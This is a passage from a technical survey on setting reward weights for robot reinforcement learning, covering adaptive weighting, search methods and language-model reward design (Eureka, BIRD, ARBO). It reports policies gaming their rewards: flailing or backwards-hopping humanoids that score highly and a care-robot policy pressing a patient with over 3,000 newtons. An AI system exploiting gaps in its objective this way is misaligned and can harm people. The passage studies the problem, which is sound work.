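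In their mathematical analysis, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong substitute the weights into the reward. For a single penalty R₁ with a limit of 1, and main reward R₀, this gives

r = R₀ − R₀R₁² − R₁³

The method also changes the form of the reward. It multiplies the main reward by 1 − R₁², much as in the products discussed earlier, and makes the penalty grow with the cube of the tilt.

They first tested ROGER on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped, with one reward for forward speed and penalties on roll and pitch. After 500 episodes, the robot walked at 0.6 m/s and exceeded a limit in one of 50,000 time steps. The best fixed weights from a grid search gave about 0.3 m/s, with three violations in 25,000 steps. The paper reports a 50% gain in speed, but these rounded speeds differ by a factor of two. Training for speed alone also gave about 0.6 m/s, but the robot tilted by more than 30°.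 They ran each method at least ten times. ROGER was also less sensitive to its settings. Limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 rad all worked without a fall, whereas some fixed weights made the robot fall during training.

The physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials, each just under an hour long, without falling. It reached 0.1 m/s after about 10 minutes and 0.3 m/s after about 40, and its tilt stayed below 10° throughout. In one trial it began to rock at around episode 220. The weight on speed dropped, the robot slowed slightly, and within a few episodes it was steady again.

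Much of this safety probably comes from the controller. A rhythm-generating network drove eight joints, with the sideways hip joints fixed, and the robot explored by varying the network's parameters once per episode. PPO normally adds noise to every action, which is much rougher on a heavy robot. No hardware trial used fixed weights, and in simulation the best fixed weights also kept the robot within its limits almost all the time. The hardware trial shows that adaptive weights can work on a real robot, but the evidence that they beat fixed weights is the higher speed in simulation.

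The method also works with PPO. In more than 20 trials on a simulated one-legged hopper, ROGER increased distance by 20% over the standard reward and cut torque by 57%. The hopper could still fall, because its balance changes more abruptly than the method assumes. A simulated humanoid failed to learn to walk with the same training settings, and the paper leaves it out of the comparison.

The method assumes that the best behaviour has penalties near zero, which is true for tilt but not for torque. If an engineer set a torque limit below what the robot needs to hold itself up, D would be 1 whenever it stood, and the reward would encourage it to go limp. The limits must therefore be attainable, as they must be in methods that treat them as hard constraints.

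### Balancing energy against the task

Engineers often have no set energy limit and want the robot to save as much energy as it can without doing its task worse. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a training rule for this goal called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), in which the task is the extrinsic reward and energy saving is the intrinsic one.

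EIPO trains two policies side by side. The first learns from the task reward J alone. The second maximises αJ − F, where F is its energy use and α a changing weight on the task. After each iteration, the program compares how well the two do the task:

α ← α + η · (J of the first policy − J of the second policy)

Here η is a step size, and α can't go below zero. The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, but its objective requires this one. If saving energy has made the second policy worse at the task, α rises and the task counts for more. If the second policy does the task better than the first, α falls and energy counts for more. In an ordinary reward J − λF, the energy weight λ is 1/α.

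The energy weight can therefore rise or fall, and the first policy provides a reference for how much the robot should be able to achieve, which a time-based schedule lacks. This approach requires training a second policy, with its own rollouts in every iteration.

The largest gain came when the task was to run as fast as possible. Mahankali and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go1 with EIPO and with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, using three seeds each.

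| Method | Energy weight λ | Peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| EIPO | Changes during training | 2.86 |
| PPO | 0 | 2.12 |
| PPO | 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| PPO | 0.001 | 1.64 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 1.62 |
| PPO | 0.02 | 1.37 |

With PPO, any fixed energy weight slowed the robot, even one as small as 0.0001, but with EIPO the robot ran faster than it did with no energy term. The constraint alone can't explain this, because it only requires the second policy to match the first. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the changing weight helps, perhaps because an energy penalty is useful at some stages of training and harmful at others. The extra rollouts might also contribute. The confidence intervals are narrow, for example 2.84 to 2.89 m/s for EIPO, but with three seeds they probably understate the variation between training runs.

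On flat ground with commands up to 1 m/s, EIPO collected more task reward than PPO did with any fixed weight, but it used slightly more energy than PPO with the tuned weight. On rough ground, EIPO used less energy than tuned PPO and tracked commands of 0.4 m/s and above better.

The real Go1 reached about 2.5 m/s with the EIPO policy and was still accelerating when the run ended. With a PPO policy trained with an energy weight of 0.01, it reached about 1.5 m/s. That PPO policy was the second slowest of the nine in simulation. Mahankali and colleagues judged the faster policies without an energy penalty too dangerous to try on the robot, so the hardware gap may be wider than it would have been against the best safe PPO policy.

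EIPO reduces tuning but doesn't eliminate it. The starting energy weight was 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others, a 25-fold difference. The method also adapts only one weight. When Mahankali and colleagues replaced energy with a smoothness reward made of torque, action size and joint acceleration, the ratios between the three terms' weights stayed fixed. With ten penalties, an engineer would therefore still have to set nine ratios.

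### The costs of changing weights

Changing the weights changes the returns that PPO's critic has to predict, even if the robot moves the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.9 on every step lowers the long-run return by 90. Multiplying the penalty by 0.3 reduces that to 27, so the critic's predictions have to fall by 63 as the schedule raises the multiplier from 0.3 to 1.

The speed of the change matters more than its total size. A linear rise over 10,000 iterations shifts this return by a negligible 0.009 per iteration, while a jump of 0.25 in the factor shifts it by 22.5 at once. Subtracting the average advantage removes most of the critic's error if that error is the same in every situation. But a jump in a foot-slip penalty affects gaits with more slipping more than those with less, and that part of the error remains until the critic adjusts. ROGER avoids some of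 this error by storing each reward term separately and applying the weights only when it combines the terms into advantages. If a critic predicts each term's return separately, changing a weight doesn't make its predictions wrong.

Raising penalty weights during training also means that total rewards from different iterations aren't comparable. A program that saves the policy with the highest reward may keep one from early in training, when the weights were low. Selecting policies by a task metric avoids this.

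The schedule adds two constants, and the right values depend on the length of training. With the constants 0.3 and 0.997, a run of 800 iterations ends with a factor of 0.90. A run of 300 iterations ends at 0.61, so its policy never trains with penalties above 61% of their listed weights. To end at 0.9 after 2,000 iterations, the exponent would have to be about 0.9988. The two extra constants are worth adding if they make a reward with 15 penalties trainable, but not if the robot already walks with fixed weights. An outer search can also learn a schedule, as population-based training does, but it needs much more computation.

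Restarting from a saved policy can reset the schedule without anyone noticing. Bora's speed curriculum had reached 1.7 m/s when one training stage ended, but it began the next stage at 1.0 m/s and stayed there for 2,000 iterations because the saved file held the network but not the curriculum level. The penalty factor should be saved too, because a reset from 1 to 0.3 would remove most of the penalty that keeps a gait smooth.

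The last drawback is that a robot may keep habits it learned while the penalties were low. In another of Bora's experiments, a humanoid trained without a penalty on its waist joint twisted its waist to the 45° limit on every step. It logged a higher reward than the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). A factor that starts at zero removes all such penalties together, so a robot may build its first gait around a posture that it later has to give up. Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid similarly kept its legs turned inward long after the stance had stopped being useful.

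Late corrections are also harder if the engineer has by then limited how much each update can change the policy. When Aractingi and colleagues introduced rough ground near the end of training, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and the clipping range to a quarter so that the robot would not forget how to walk on flat ground. Such settings also preserve bad habits. It is therefore safer to raise the penalties to full weight well before training ends, and to start them above zero if the robot will move under a small penalty. Posture terms can often start at full weight, since they rarely make standing more rewarding than walking.

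## How do optimisers search for weights?

A schedule changes the weights during training, but someone still has to choose their final values. A search program can find these values by trial and error, as an engineer does, except that it compares policies by a numerical score instead of by watching the robot move.

### The outer loop and its cost

The search puts a second loop around training. A program proposes a set of weights, trains a policy with them, scores the policy on a task metric and uses the score to choose the next set. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, whose own method has a language model write the rewards, give a general statement of the problem. For weights, it becomes:

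w* = the w that maximises F(policy trained with w)

No formula gives the task metric, F, for a new set of weights, so the program has to train a policy with those weights to measure it.

Total reward can't serve as F, because larger weights inflate it, as they did in the runs by Khandelwal and Gupta.

The cost of a search is a simple product:

cost = sets of weights × seeds per set × hours per training run

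Testing fifty sets of weights with three seeds each, at three hours per run, takes 450 hours, or nearly 19 days on one graphics card. The same search takes ten hours with the four-minute runs that Rudin and colleagues achieved on flat ground.

For *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues trained 1,000 policies for a wheeled robot, 100 at a time. Each took about 12 hours, for a total of 12,000 hours. Using more machines shortens the wait but leaves the total computing time unchanged. It also means that the optimiser has to choose new weights without the results of the runs still in progress, which number 99 when 100 run at once. Chiang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the number of parallel runs well below the total.

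Stopping weak candidates early saves time but can discard good weights. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) found in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* that some of their searched rewards reached their best performance only very late in training. A safer way to save time is to train each candidate with one seed, then repeat only the best candidates with more seeds. A hundred candidates with one seed each, plus ten more seeds for each of the best five, take 150 runs, the same as fifty candidates with three seeds each.

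Another option is to search in an easier simulator. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, searched for a simulated quadcopter's weights while randomising only its target position. They then used those weights to train new policies while also varying the quadcopter's mass and starting pose. The results were comparable to those from hand-tuned weights.

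### Grids and random search

A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Random search repeatedly draws each weight independently from a range, trains with those weights, and keeps the set that performs best. It usually makes better use of the same number of runs. A five-by-five grid over two weights takes 25 runs but tests only five values of each weight, whereas 25 random draws test 25 values of each. If only one of the two weights affects the result, the 25 grid runs test just five meaningfully different settings.

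Weights are best drawn on a logarithmic scale. If an optimiser draws evenly between 0.0001 and 1, about 90% of its draws are above 0.1, so it hardly tests small weights. On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten in that range gets a quarter of the draws.

The number of runs random search needs depends on the share of settings that work. Suppose each weight works anywhere in one half of its logarithmic range. With two such weights, a quarter of all settings work, and 11 runs give a 95% chance of finding one. With twelve, only one setting in 4,096 works, and a 95% chance requires about 12,300 runs. But if only three of the twelve weights matter, 23 runs are enough. Random search is therefore a reasonable first choice when a few weights dominate, even if the reward has many terms.

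More elaborate methods don't always beat random sampling. Xie and colleagues compared four ways of choosing new starting points on 30 artificial functions with two inputs, where 1 was the highest possible value. All four also took gradient steps between new starting points, with 100 steps in total. Random sampling averaged 0.84. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which draws candidates from a normal distribution and then shifts and reshapes it towards the best ones, averaged 0.81. The cross-entropy method, which is similar but simpler, averaged 0.59. Xie and colleagues' own rule, which favours weights unlike those already tried, averaged 0.87. The standard deviations were between 0.25 and 0.39, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.87 is small by comparison. CMA and the cross-entropy method both need a batch of candidates before each move, which is a disadvantage when trials are few.

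### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores from all runs so far and uses it to choose the next run. Training a robot policy takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian optimisation over other search methods under those conditions.

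The model is usually a Gaussian process. For any set of weights, it predicts a score and gives a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. It assumes that similar weights give similar scores, so its predictions are more certain near weights that the program has already tried.

Suppose an engineer is setting the weights on torque and action rate, and considers three values for each: a tenth of the published value, the published value and ten times the published value. This gives nine combinations. The task metric is the share of test runs in which the robot stays within 0.2 m/s of its commanded velocity and doesn't fall.

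Before the first run, the model predicts 50% for every setting, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It allows for another 5 points of variation between seeds. The correlation between two settings is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in factors of ten. This correlation is 0.61 for settings that differ tenfold in one weight and 0.37 for settings that differ tenfold in both.

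The published weights score 60%, which is 10 points better than predicted. For a setting with a correlation of 0.61, this one result raises the prediction by

10 × 0.61 × 20² / (20² + 5²) = 5.7 points

With several results, the program solves a small set of linear equations, so that runs close to each other don't count as independent evidence.

The engineer also tries multiplying the torque weight by ten, which scores 20% because the robot often stands still. Multiplying the action-rate weight by ten instead scores 70%. The table shows the model's predictions for the six remaining settings.

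| Torque weight | Action-rate weight | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | × 10 | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| × 0.1 | × 1 | 67 | 15 | 82 |
| × 0.1 | × 0.1 | 57 | 18 | 75 |
| × 1 | × 0.1 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| × 10 | × 10 | 42 | 13 | 55 |
| × 10 | × 0.1 | 31 | 16 | 47 |

An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose which setting to try next. One of the simplest rules adds a constant multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted score and picks the setting with the highest total. The last column shows the totals for a constant of 1. A setting can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is uncertain. Repeating the best run so far would have a total of only 73, since its score is already fairly certain.

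The program therefore trains with a tenth of the torque weight and ten times the action-rate weight. Suppose the policy scores 85%. The model's prediction for this setting rises from 68% to 83.5%, slightly below the measured score because one run may have been lucky, and its standard deviation falls from 16 to 5 points. The prediction for the neighbouring setting, with the published action-rate weight, also rises, from 67% to 75%. The totals for the two settings are now 88.3 and 88.0, so the program repeats the new best setting with another seed.

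Real searches use continuous ranges instead of nine points. Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with slightly more trials than parameters, such as 6 trials for 2 weights or 16 for 12. They also prefer acquisition rules that don't require the user to choose a constant.

When the search ends, these optimisers select the tried setting with the best predicted score rather than the best measured score, because measured scores are partly luck. If 100 settings were equally good and scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best single run would score about 12.5 points above the average. This luck doesn't harm someone who only wants to use that policy, but anyone who reuses the weights will probably get a lower score from the next policy trained with them.

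The method has limits for rewards with many terms. Stenger and colleagues describe controllers that typically have fewer than ten parameters to tune, while many locomotion rewards have 15 or more terms. The usual model also treats the score as a smooth function of the weights, but a small change in weight can switch a robot from walking to standing still. Near such a switch, the model may predict a moderate score for weights that make the robot stand still.

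### Population-based training

The methods described so far start every policy from scratch. Population-based training trains many policies at once and changes their reward weights during training. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) used it in *DexPBT* to train simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up, throw and turn objects.

In their main experiments, eight policies trained on eight graphics cards, each with its own five reward coefficients and its own learning settings. After an initial 200 million simulation steps, the program compared the policies every 20 million steps:

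- The best 30% continued unchanged.
- The middle 40% kept their networks, but the program changed some of their coefficients and learning settings.
- The worst 30% each took over the network and settings of a randomly chosen policy from the best group, again with some changes.

At each change, an ordinary setting had a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. A policy with new settings then had 50 million steps to adapt before the next comparison.

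An optimiser that changes the weights during training produces a history of weights as well as a policy. The policy may have learned to reach for an object under one set of weights and to turn it under another. Anyone who wants to repeat the result may need the whole history, because training a new policy with only the final weights may not work. Similarly, a robot may fail to learn to walk if penalties have full weight from the start of training.

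The search can find a useful schedule without anyone specifying its shape, but it favours changes that improve the score quickly. If a heavier penalty lowers a policy's score for 100 million steps and raises it later, the program may replace the policy before its score rises. The adaptation period reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Petrenko and colleagues compared the best of the eight policies from population-based training with the best of eight ordinary PPO runs that used the same computation. Population-based training did substantially better on all five tasks, and on three of them ordinary training made almost no progress. When one arm had to turn objects, none of the eight ordinary runs reached the required precision of 1 cm. Two arms trained with the population-based method achieved almost 40 successes in a row, out of a maximum of 50.

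Better reward weights probably explain only a small part of this gain. The paper lists the starting and final coefficients for the best policy in one experiment.

| Reward coefficient | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand towards the object | 50 | 74.8 | × 1.50 |
| Lifting the object | 20 | 22.1 | × 1.11 |
| Bonus for having picked it up | 300 | 414.4 | × 1.38 |
| Moving the object towards the target | 200 | 263.5 | × 1.32 |
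| Bonus for success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | × 1.32 |

Most of the coefficients rose together. Petrenko and colleagues normalise both advantages and returns, so scaling all the coefficients by a common factor has little effect. Relative to the success bonus, no coefficient changed by more than 17%. These ratios could have changed more in the middle of training, but the paper plots histories only for learning settings. Over the same run, PPO's clipping range grew from 0.10 to 0.26, and the number of passes over each batch of data fell from two to one. Copying good policies also concentrates computation on promising behaviour, whatever the weights. Measuring what the weights contributed would require repeating the experiment with the reward coefficients fixed.

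Larger populations did better still. With 32 policies, each trained for ten billion steps, the best policy achieved more than 42 successes in a row on the one-arm turning task. At the reported speed, that experiment takes about 1,900 GPU hours, compared with 240 for a standard one-arm experiment.

### Results of searches on robot tasks

Searching for reward parameters predates these methods. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes work that evolved such parameters for small Cyber Rodent robots. *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2024) reports a grid search on two simulated quadrupeds. The table compares the searches.

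| Study | Weights searched | Budget | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 6 for reaching a goal, 4 for following a path | 1,000 training runs of 12 hours | Hand-tuned reward and network | Score of 0.90 against 0.54 for reaching a goal; 0.56 against 0.26 for following a path |
| Faust and colleagues | 3 or 4 | Up to 1,000 training runs per search | A search over learning settings instead | Better on 4 of 4 tasks with soft actor-critic and 2 of 4 with PPO |
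| Petrenko and colleagues | 5, plus learning settings | 8 policies for 30 to 40 hours | Best of 8 ordinary runs | Better on 5 of 5 tasks |
| Kim, Kim and Park | 2 | 28 combinations for one robot, 16 for the other | None | Best region differed between robots |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 to 9 | Under 1.5 hours per search on one graphics card | Hand-tuned weights | Similar success rates |

Chiang and colleagues' gains over hand tuning are the largest, but they don't come from weights alone. They used a form of CMA to search first for the reward and then for the sizes of the neural networks. For path following, the first search also set how far apart the waypoints were and how close the robot had to get to each. They say the robot followed paths well only after they included these settings.

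The advantage also shrank in new buildings. The searched policy followed paths successfully in 98.7% of runs there, and the hand-tuned one in 88.3%. For reaching a goal, the success rates were 89% and 86.5%. If each rate is an average over 300 runs (100 in each of three buildings), a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The searched policies did move better, since the hand-tuned ones kept switching between forward and reverse and spinning as they went.

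An engineer who reads searched weights as a statement of priorities could badly misjudge them. In the reward for reaching a goal, the search set a penalty of 0.446 for each time step of a fifth of a second and 0.120 for a collision, so the penalty for a collision was about a quarter of the penalty for one step's delay. That makes sense only if a collision also ends the robot's chance of earning the 16-point bonus at the goal. For path following, the same program chose a collision penalty of 34.

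Faust and colleagues asked whether computing time is better used to tune the reward or the learning algorithm. They used a Gaussian process to choose the weights for four simulated tasks and compared this with a search over settings such as the learning rate. Their largest gain was 489%, for a humanoid trained with soft actor-critic to travel as far as possible. With PPO, which most legged-robot projects use, searching for weights was better on only two of the four tasks. They scored each policy over 50 test runs, which doesn't show how well a policy trained with the same weights but another seed would perform.

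Kim, Kim and Park trained all the combinations on their grid at the same time in one simulator. They split about 4,090 simulated robots among the combinations, which gave each one 146 robots for the 25 kg ANYmal and 256 for their own 260 kg robot. The search therefore needs little computation, but the best weights for a policy that learns from 146 robots may not be the best for one that learns from 4,000. They varied only the velocity and torque weights because searching over all the others would have needed too much computation. ANYmal's scores peaked near the middle of the grid. The heavy robot's scores instead dropped sharply, and at the lowest velocity weight it learned to stand still whatever the torque weight. For both robots, the regions of the grid that worked best on rough ground and on stairs overlapped.

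MORSE, a method by Xie and colleagues, handled the most weights on a legged robot, searching over nine reward terms from Isaac Lab for the Unitree A1. Besides scoring candidates, it estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the trained policy and moves the weights in the direction that should raise the task score. If progress stops while the success rate is still low, it usually jumps to a new set of weights and resets the policy. The weights can either be fixed or vary with the robot's situation.

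The jumps matter because the gradient can lead to a poor solution. In a modified pole-balancing task, following the gradient alone gave 30% success. Adding regular resets raised this to 50%, about the same as the best setting from a grid search. Xie and colleagues trained policies with about 100 random sets of weights for a simulated walker and found a score surface with many peaks. They seem to have trained one policy per set, so some of the peaks may come from differences between random seeds. If the jumps come too often, the program rejects good weights before the policy has learned to use them.

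These results support automated search for small sets of weights, up to about nine, but provide little evidence about rewards with 15 or 20 terms. The comparisons with hand tuning rarely include how many hours the hand tuning took, so they can't show whether the search saved effort.

### Scoring on a real robot

All five studies scored their candidates in simulation. Chiang and colleagues also tested their policies on a real Fetch robot, but only after the search, so the tests did not influence the weights. The robot followed a path of about 80 metres three times without a collision. The only failures the team saw involved obstacles below the robot's laser scanner, such as people's feet.

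Searches that score reward weights on hardware seem rare. Stenger and colleagues review 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware, but these tuned the parameters of controllers and robots, such as feedback gains. A gain can be tested directly on the robot, perhaps in half a minute, whereas a reward weight first needs a full training run. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong adjusted reward weights on a real quadruped, but within each training run, without an outer loop.

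Testing candidates on the robot need not add much time to a search. If training takes three hours in simulation and a hardware test takes five minutes, 30 candidates need 90 hours of training and two and a half hours on the robot. Damage to the robot is the greater risk, because a search tries unusual weights and some of the resulting policies will shake or fall. An engineer could reject those policies in simulation and test only the rest on hardware. Stenger and colleagues also describe safe versions of Bayesian optimisation, which aim to avoid dangerous trials.

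### The choice of task metric

The main objection to automated search is that it only moves the designer's judgement from the weights to the task metric, which someone still has to write. The search will exploit whatever the metric leaves out. In the worked example, the metric counted falls and velocity errors but ignored torque. The search cut the torque weight to a tenth, which was right under that metric but could overheat a real robot's motors.

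Faust and colleagues saw this kind of failure when training a simulated humanoid to stand up. They ran one search with the task's standard total reward as the score and another with the height the humanoid reached. The first produced the only policy that stood up fully, but that policy kept falling and standing up again. The second produced a stable policy that rose only to just above kneeling. Neither score measured the obvious goal of standing up and staying up.

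A metric can also contain hidden weights, so an engineer who avoids choosing weights for the reward may still choose them for the metric without noticing. Kim, Kim and Park's gait score combines torque, velocity tracking, body tilt and distance travelled without separate weights, which amounts to giving each a weight of one. The velocity part can't exceed 1, while joint torques can reach tens of newton-metres, so torque could dominate the score unless the code rescales it.

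MORSE depends more directly on earlier hand tuning. A trial with the A1 succeeds if the velocity error stays below 0.22 and the action rate below 40. Xie and colleagues set such limits by training a policy with the hand-tuned weights and measuring how it moved, and for some tasks they adjusted the criteria so that this policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. For a new robot with no tuned weights, the engineer would have to choose the limits from experience. The two limits also don't cover torque, joint acceleration or tilt, which all have terms in the reward, so a policy could match the hand-tuned one's success rate and still do worse on these.

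Even so, a few metrics are easier to state than a dozen weights. An engineer may know that a robot should stay within 0.2 m/s of its command, never fall and keep its torque below 40 N·m. These limits have units and keep their meaning when another term is added to the reward, whereas the meaning of a torque weight of −0.0002 depends on the other terms. Faust and colleagues' results offer some support. Across their tasks, searches scored by distance or height alone produced policies about as good as those from searches scored by the standard reward, with its carefully chosen weights. The walking humanoids travelled farthest when distance was the score.

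The metric can also be simpler than anything a robot could learn from directly. For their goal-reaching task, Chiang and colleagues used only whether the robot arrived. Such a score works only if at least some early candidates succeed, as Faust and colleagues point out for standing up. In that task, few policies reached the full height of 1.4 metres, but many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres. A yes-or-no score would rate all the stuck policies the same, whereas an optimiser can use height to rank them.

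The reply is strongest for tasks with a clear outcome, such as reaching a goal or holding an object in place. It is weaker for walking, where many reward terms exist because velocity error doesn't measure shaking, stamping or awkward posture. If each of these needs its own limit, there can be almost as many limits as weights. Adding the metrics into one score doesn't help either, because that requires weights again. A better approach is to maximise one metric and set limits on the others, which some versions of Bayesian optimisation can do.

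Mistakes in a metric are faster to correct than mistakes in a reward. If the program has saved every policy, the engineer can add a torque limit to the metric after the search and rescore them all in minutes, without new training. If none of the saved policies meets the limit, the search has to continue, but the optimiser can use the new scores to choose which weights to try next.

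## Do language models find better weights?

The optimisers in the last section can change only the numbers in a reward that a person has already written. A language model, which generates text and code, can also rewrite the formula. It can add a term, delete a penalty or replace a squared penalty with a kernel, and it picks new weights when it does. These rewards often outperform hand-written ones on benchmark tasks. But the few experiments that test terms and weights separately suggest that language models are better at choosing terms and that numerical optimisers are better at setting the weights.

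### The loop

Most current methods follow the loop in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023):

1. The program gives the language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the reward. The code shows which quantities a reward could use.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions. Each one returns its terms separately as well as their total.
3. PPO trains a policy with each reward, and the program scores the policies on a task metric.
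4. The program picks the reward with the best policy and lists how the value of each term changed during training.
5. The model reads this list and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka runs five such rounds and repeats the search five times, which makes 400 rewards per task. In each revision, the model can change a number, change the form of a term or add a term.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for training a simulated arm to press a button. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The model then received the training curves for the best reward's terms, such as reaching and pressing, and revised that reward.

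The feedback resembles an engineer's check of how much each term contributes to the reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to rescale, rewrite or discard any term whose value hardly changes during training, and to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. The second rule can mislead, because a large contribution doesn't always affect what the robot learns.

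### Eureka's result and its successors

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write rewards, on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots and dexterous hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka beat the human reward on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

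PPO's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage, but Eureka could try 400 rewards against the same metric that decided the comparison. The result therefore shows that a large automated search can beat a good existing reward on a given metric, but not that the model would beat an engineer who had 400 training runs.

DrEureka, a 2024 successor, extended the method to real robots. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, its prompt also asks for smooth, stable motion. After the reward search, DrEureka measures how far each physical property of the simulator can vary before the policy fails. The language model then proposes ranges for randomising these properties, and the researchers compare the resulting policies on the robot.

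Later methods mostly change which earlier rewards the model gets to revise, or how the program judges a policy:

- Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, keep a population of rewards instead of a single winner, and can rank them by human preference.
- Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a search tree, so that the program can return to an earlier branch.
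- Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, consider success rates too coarse a signal. Their method, RDA, has a vision-language model score images of the robot instead.
- *R^2E* (2026) gives the language model separate roles for exploring and for cautious refinement, and keeps the best rewards as fixed references so that the search stays stable.

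### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own tasks, language model and training budget, so their results are hard to compare. BIRD, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, removes most of these differences. The team, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework and compared six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA, *R* and CARD. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained only four.

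The 21 tasks came from four suites covering arm manipulation, simple simulated bodies, care robots and a humanoid. REvolve scored highest on three suites and RDA on the humanoid one. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given that it used a tenth of the training. It saves runs by first checking that a new reward ranks successful recordings above failed ones, much like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

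The team then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- giving the model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

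If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% intervals would still make an average of about 0.75 choices look helpful by chance, so one of the four could be a false positive. Many of the other 26 had uncertain effects and may help on some tasks.

The four do not include feedback on individual terms. Ma and colleagues had found that removing this feedback from Eureka cut the average normalised score by 28.6% on their nine-task group, and by much more on the harder tasks. The two tests used different tasks and language models, and a newer model may need less help to find the faulty term. BIRD did not vary the model that wrote the rewards, so it can't show whether this is the case.

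### Why the gains shrink

In BIRD, each additional round improved the policies less than the one before. The team suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients instead of changing the structure much.

This is plausible, but gains would shrink even if the model learned nothing between rounds. Suppose the quality of each reward is a random draw from a normal distribution and the program keeps the best one so far. The best of eight draws averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A second round of eight raises this to 1.77, a gain of 0.35, but the fifth round adds only 0.09.

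One of BIRD's experiments supports this simpler explanation. The team ran Eureka on the ten arm tasks and split 80 candidates into different numbers of rounds. A single round of 80, with no feedback, had an average success rate about 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16, with a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.02. Ma and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, when two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32. Feedback did seem to help in BIRD when there were few candidates. With only 16, a single round did worst on three of the ten tasks, but the other seven showed no clear pattern or favoured fewer rounds.

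The team also measured how far the best reward in each round was from the one supplied with the task. On their distance scale, 0 means that two rewards favour the same behaviour, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the arm tasks, the distance stayed near 0.2 for three of the four methods and near 0.3 for the fourth. Over five rounds, it fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the supplied reward was almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score. Revision was therefore not recovering the supplied reward. However, the measure can't show whether the model changed weights or terms, because a reward can change considerably and stay at the same distance.

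### High scores for strange movement

To see how the winning policies moved, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

On humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for this suite were the lowest possible.

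The team wrote two simple policies by hand to check whether the metric was at fault. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The reference reward allows these movements, so a better search would not remove them. In a care task, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed on it with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

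There were only two raters, both from the research team and so with a stake in the results, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. The verdict on the humanoid is still hard to dispute, because the ratings were almost unanimous and the handwritten policies exploit the same weakness.

A vision-language model's judgement is not yet a reliable replacement for the metric. The model's ratings were least accurate for high-scoring policies, where a search has to tell good candidates from very good ones. Written feedback from people worked better in a test by Ma and colleagues, in which a person described what was wrong with a humanoid's running after each round. The resulting policy ran more slowly, with a forward velocity score of 5.58 against 7.53, but 15 of 20 viewers preferred it.

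### An agent that reads its own records

The methods in BIRD use fixed rules to decide which past rewards to show the language model. In ARBO, a system by Li and colleagues, the model selects them itself. ARBO stores every reward with its score, the training curve of each term and any error message. An agent (a language model that can run commands and read files) searches these records, writes notes on what went wrong and proposes the next rewards. It cannot change the scores or the metric.

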